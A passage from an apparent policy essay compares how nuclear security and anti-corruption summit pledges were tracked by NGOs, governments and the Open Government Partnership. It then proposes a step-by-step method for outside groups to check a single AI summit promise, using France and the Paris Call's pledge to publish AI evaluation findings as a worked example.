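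Two American NGOs, the Arms Control Association and the Partnership for Global Security, tracked progress on the house gifts. The Arms Control Association's *Report on Status of NSS Commitments* (2011) found that about 60 per cent were complete after one year. *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Balza, 2012) put the figure at about 80 per cent by February 2012. It did not assess the communiqué, which was full of qualifications such as "as appropriate" and set no measurable goals for individual countries. The AI declarations have much the same weakness.

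The rates overstate countries' follow-through, because a house gift could be something a country had just finished. Chile had shipped out its last highly enriched uranium before the summit opened. Britain had ratified the treaty on nuclear terrorism seven months earlier. The United States and Russia kept one promise during the summit by signing a protocol on plutonium.

Other pledges took real work. Ukraine kept its promise to give up all its highly enriched uranium by 2012, so it had none to guard when the conflict over Crimea began. But the United States expected to provide more than $60 million in return, which gave Ukraine a stronger reason to act than two NGOs' assessment did.

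Governments at the nuclear security summits were reluctant to report on non-binding pledges, and they rejected a reporting template at an early planning meeting for the 2012 summit in Seoul. Yet *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Parker, 2016) describes how more than 90 per cent of participants submitted voluntary progress reports in 2012 and again in 2014. It attributes much of the progress on pledges to the prospect of the next summit, because no leader wanted to arrive looking weak on security. In its final count, over 90 per cent of the 2010 pledges were complete by the Seoul summit.

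The researchers also improved their own method for the 2016 edition by sending each country's draft profile to its embassy in Washington. Several governments replied with corrections or additions, but the researchers made the final decision on what to include.

The American government's own count was lower. The White House's *Nuclear Security Summits* (2016) reported that participants had made over 260 national commitments at the first three summits and carried out more than three-quarters of them. The count may be lower because participants had had less time to carry out the later pledges.

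| Pledges | Who checked | Number checked | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington 2010, after one year | Two NGOs | Over 60 | About 60% |
| Washington 2010, after nearly two years | The same NGOs | 67 | About 80% |
| First three nuclear summits, by 2016 | US government | Over 260 | Over 75% |
| London 2016, after 16 months | Transparency International's chapters and partners | 384 or 453 | 17% |
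| London 2016, after about five years | Transparency International UK and other chapters | About 180 | 21.7% |

The table can't show which kind of checking works best. The nuclear pledges were fewer and often easier, and *Descending From the Summit* (Tobey 2016), a review of the nuclear summit process, calls the circumstances behind the meetings unusual, if not unique. Governments also complete more pledges as time passes, whether or not anyone checks. Still, the AI summits share one advantage with the nuclear summits, which is that governments meet repeatedly. They lack house gifts, the specific national pledges that governments brought to the nuclear summits. The Swiss hosts could ask each government to bring one such pledge to Geneva in 2027, which would need no treaty or agreed common text.

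### Would official reviewers do better?

The Open Government Partnership (OGP) comes closer to a treaty body. Its member governments work with civil society to write action plans, which usually last about two years, and researchers from its Independent Reporting Mechanism assess each commitment. According to OGP's *OGP Commitments that Include a Summit Pledge*, they count a commitment as complete if the government has substantially or fully carried it out by the end of the plan.

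In London, OGP members agreed to put their summit pledges into their national action plans "where appropriate". Raymond, Marín and colleagues (2018), in *Anti-Corruption Summit Pledges and OGP National Action Plans*, found that 28 countries had included 85 of their 479 pledges, or 18 per cent, by June 2018. Colombia had included 12 and Indonesia none. Some governments were already drafting their plans when the summit took place.

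By 2021, the Open Government Partnership (OGP) had counted 93 London pledges in the plans. Governments had carried out about one in five, close to the rate for the pledges that Transparency International tracked. So official review did not visibly raise completion. It may still have helped, because the pledges in the plans were slightly more ambitious than OGP's usual anti-corruption commitments, and because outsiders were also monitoring the pledges in Transparency International's group. A proper test would compare reviewed pledges with similar ones that nobody reviewed.

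The Open Government Partnership (OGP) has more data on its members' commitments in general. *OGP Vital Signs* (2021), a review of its first ten years, found that governments that regularly discussed their plans with civil society completed more of their commitments, even after adjustments for region and quality of governance. The analysis does not assess causes.

Good scores can also mean little. Schuman (2025) wrote in *United States' 2022-2024 Results Report* that the United States had met many of its objectives, but that most were tasks the government had already set itself, not goals it had agreed with civil society. The next administration then reversed some of that progress.

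OGP could still provide a reviewer for some AI promises. Fifteen countries have already put pledges from another series, the Summit for Democracy, into their OGP plans. Six of the eight countries on every AI summit list were OGP members in 2018: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and South Korea. The plans are about openness, so a promise to publish test results would fit well. A promise to agree risk thresholds would fit only if it included some public participation or disclosure.

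### Does public pressure work?

Research on human rights suggests that public pressure sometimes works and sometimes leads governments to replace one kind of abuse with another. In *Sticks and Stones* (2008), the political scientist Emilie Hafner-Burton used data on 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 to compare what governments did after Amnesty International, the news media or the UN publicized abuses. Governments whose abuses were publicized often improved political rights, for example by holding elections, but many continued or increased killings and torture.

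Hafner-Burton's two explanations are that some governments can change a law more easily than they can control their police, and that others use violence to offset the reforms they make under pressure. The AI equivalent of the second would be a government that opens a public database of test results while quietly giving its testers access to fewer models. A shadow report that covered only the database would miss the reduced access.

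Ratings have a better record. Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons, in *Politics by Number* (2015), studied the US State Department's annual report on human trafficking, which sorts countries into tiers. They found that countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report began to cover them, and also if it put them on a watch list.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to publish grades, but the grader was the United States, which can withhold some aid from countries in the lowest tier, a threat an NGO can't make. A law is also fairly easy to pass and to check for, and it is weak evidence that traffickers go to prison.

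It also matters who makes the criticism. *The Relational Politics of Shame* (2018), by Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten, analysed the recommendations that states give each other in the UN's Universal Periodic Review. States criticised their strategic partners more gently, but governments accepted recommendations from partners more often than very similar ones from other states. Jack Snyder has argued that shaming by outsiders can provoke anger, which local leaders then use to rally support. Neither work is about AI, but both suggest that a French group should write the report on France. The London tracker's reliance on local chapters was therefore sensible, despite the problems with its grading.

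### Objections

A government can ignore a report on a voluntary pledge, because no committee will ask about it. Even members of the Open Government Partnership (OGP) can be slow to account for their commitments. Britain's 2021 to 2023 plan ended in December 2023, and the government published its *UK National Action Plan for Open Government 2021-2023 Implementation Self-assessment* (2025) two years later.

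But some governments do respond when they care about the result. The United States was unhappy with its London grades and discussed them with Transparency International, and most countries at the nuclear summits eventually reported on themselves. A parliamentary committee is the best substitute for a treaty body, and it is available now. It can question ministers and publish their answers, but this is a much weaker form of accountability, as British MPs have had plenty of uninformative answers about AI testing.

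Another worry is that governments will learn to promise less, or more vaguely. The evidence is indirect and mildly reassuring. According to Transparency International, by 2017 governments had completed one in five of the ambitious commitments they made in London, compared with one in ten of the unambitious ones and 4 per cent of those in between. Open Government Partnership's *OGP Vital Signs* (2021) reports no clear relationship between ambition and completion, so an ambitious government need not expect a bad score. At the nuclear summits, countries made about 60 national pledges in 2010 and about 100 new ones in 2012, while NGOs were checking the first set.

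None of these figures shows what governments promised after a poor grade, which matters most here. Schuman's complaint also suggests a less obvious danger, that governments will promise only what they already planned to do. Grading each promise before checking it, as Transparency International did, would at least make this visible. The New Delhi Declaration shows that governments can write vague texts even without a tracker to worry about.

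States can avoid being held to a commitment by refusing to sign it, as the United States and China did with the Paris Call. The reporter can still list the countries that did not sign and check their conduct against older texts they endorsed.

A reporter also shouldn't rank countries by the share of promises they have kept, because this can reward governments for making weak ones. Barrington compared Russia, which made a few weak commitments in London and progressed on them, with Afghanistan, which made many difficult ones. By September 2017, Afghanistan had completed none of its commitments and 60 per cent of them were inactive.

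Funding is a harder problem. Raymond and Whiffen (2019) disclose in *Tackling Corruption* that the British aid department supported the London tracker, so one of the governments under review was helping to pay for it. Readers can't see what a group chose to leave out, but there is no obvious sign that the money softened the published findings. The British chapter criticised its own government for missing three deadlines in 2017, and in 2020 it was still complaining that there was no public register of overseas companies that own British property.

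Foundations paid for the nuclear reports, which avoided that conflict, but the researchers still depended on governments for information. Most countries' statements from the 2010 summit were not public, so the researchers had to use a list of pledges released by the White House. Large institutions have similar problems. The World Bank, for example, ended its ranking of business regulation in 2021 after an investigation into changes to the data for China and other countries. With AI, pressure could also come from companies. Partnership on AI's planned report, for example, is partly funded by its partners.

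The cleanest way to avoid conflicts of interest is to refuse money from anyone under review, though this may leave a small group with no funding. At a minimum, readers should expect a group to publish its funding sources and the evidence for every grade.

### A minimum design

The design below is the author's own proposal, and no organisation has adopted it. A treaty body provides a fixed text, a reporting duty, an expert audience, repeated reviews and public findings. The design is meant to replace these with things an outside group can arrange for itself.

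1. Choose one government and one promise that the government could fail to keep. Save a dated copy of the text and the list of signatories.
2. Record what the government was already doing when it signed, so that it gets no credit for old work.
3. Publish the test, the dates of the checks and the meaning of each verdict before collecting evidence. Include separate verdicts for "no evidence found" and "withdrawn".
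4. Send the ministry written questions, use freedom of information laws, and look for evidence that the promise has been kept as well as evidence that it has not.
5. Have two people reach a verdict separately, and ask an outside expert to review both. Publish any disagreement.
6. Send the draft to the government, allow a month for corrections, and print its reply.
7. Give the report to a parliamentary committee before the next summit, then repeat the check a year later.

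The fourth and sixth steps substitute for the duty to report. They can't force a ministry to answer, but they record its failure to do so. The embassy drafts in the nuclear project show that this is practical, and cross-checking with the American government before publication might have prevented the London tracker's worst mistakes.

NDI, an American organisation that supports democracy abroad, recommends in its guide to shadow reports that a coalition do the work, with outside funding and at least one full-time employee. That is sensible for a report on a whole treaty, but a report on one promise should need much less, perhaps a few weeks of one researcher's time and some help from the reviewers. Starting small also makes the report easier to repeat, and the London project shows how hard it is to keep hundreds of grades up to date.

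### An example: France and the Paris Call

This example, also the author's own, uses the Paris Call's promise to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and create a shared repository. France is a fair country to start with because it hosted the meeting, appears on both published lists of signatories, and has a public body that tests AI models.

The promise has two parts, which should be judged separately. France can publish its own findings by itself, but it can't build a shared repository alone. If no repository exists, the signatories as a group have not delivered it, and on this part the report on France should cover only what France did to get it started.

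There is little to use as a baseline. French testers took part in the safety institutes' third joint exercise, which didn't name the models tested. The Paris Call doesn't mention naming models, so it would be unfair to mark France down for withholding the names. The report could instead record how many published findings identify a model.

A first check could take place a month before the Geneva summit in 2027 and a second in November, a year after the signing. The text sets no deadline, so the first check should describe progress without giving a verdict. The second could use these rules:

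| What the evidence shows in November 2027 | Verdict on France |
|---|---|
| France has published the non-sensitive findings of all its completed evaluations in the agreed format | Kept |
| It has published some of them, or has used a format of its own | Partly kept |
| It has completed evaluations with non-sensitive findings and published none | Not kept so far |
| It has completed no evaluations since signing | Not applicable |
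| Public sources show nothing and the ministry has not answered | No evidence found |
| A minister has announced that France no longer stands by the promise | Withdrawn |

The weak point is the word "non-sensitive", because a government could call everything sensitive. The group should therefore ask how many evaluations France has completed, how many it has published in full or in part, and how many it has withheld entirely. If France gives these numbers but withholds every finding, the reviewers should ask for a general reason in each case, such as that the finding contains details of a weapon or of a flaw the developer has not yet fixed.

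French groups could also ask for the promise to be included in France's next Open Government Partnership (OGP) plan, which would give the promise an official reviewer and an end date. The last plan ran from 2023 to 2025, and OGP's reviewers published their draft assessment of it for comment in November 2026, according to OGP.

The group should send the finished report to the French parliament's office for science and technology and to the Swiss hosts. If the ministry has not replied by then, the group should print its questions and the date it sent them, so that a member of parliament can ask the minister the same questions.
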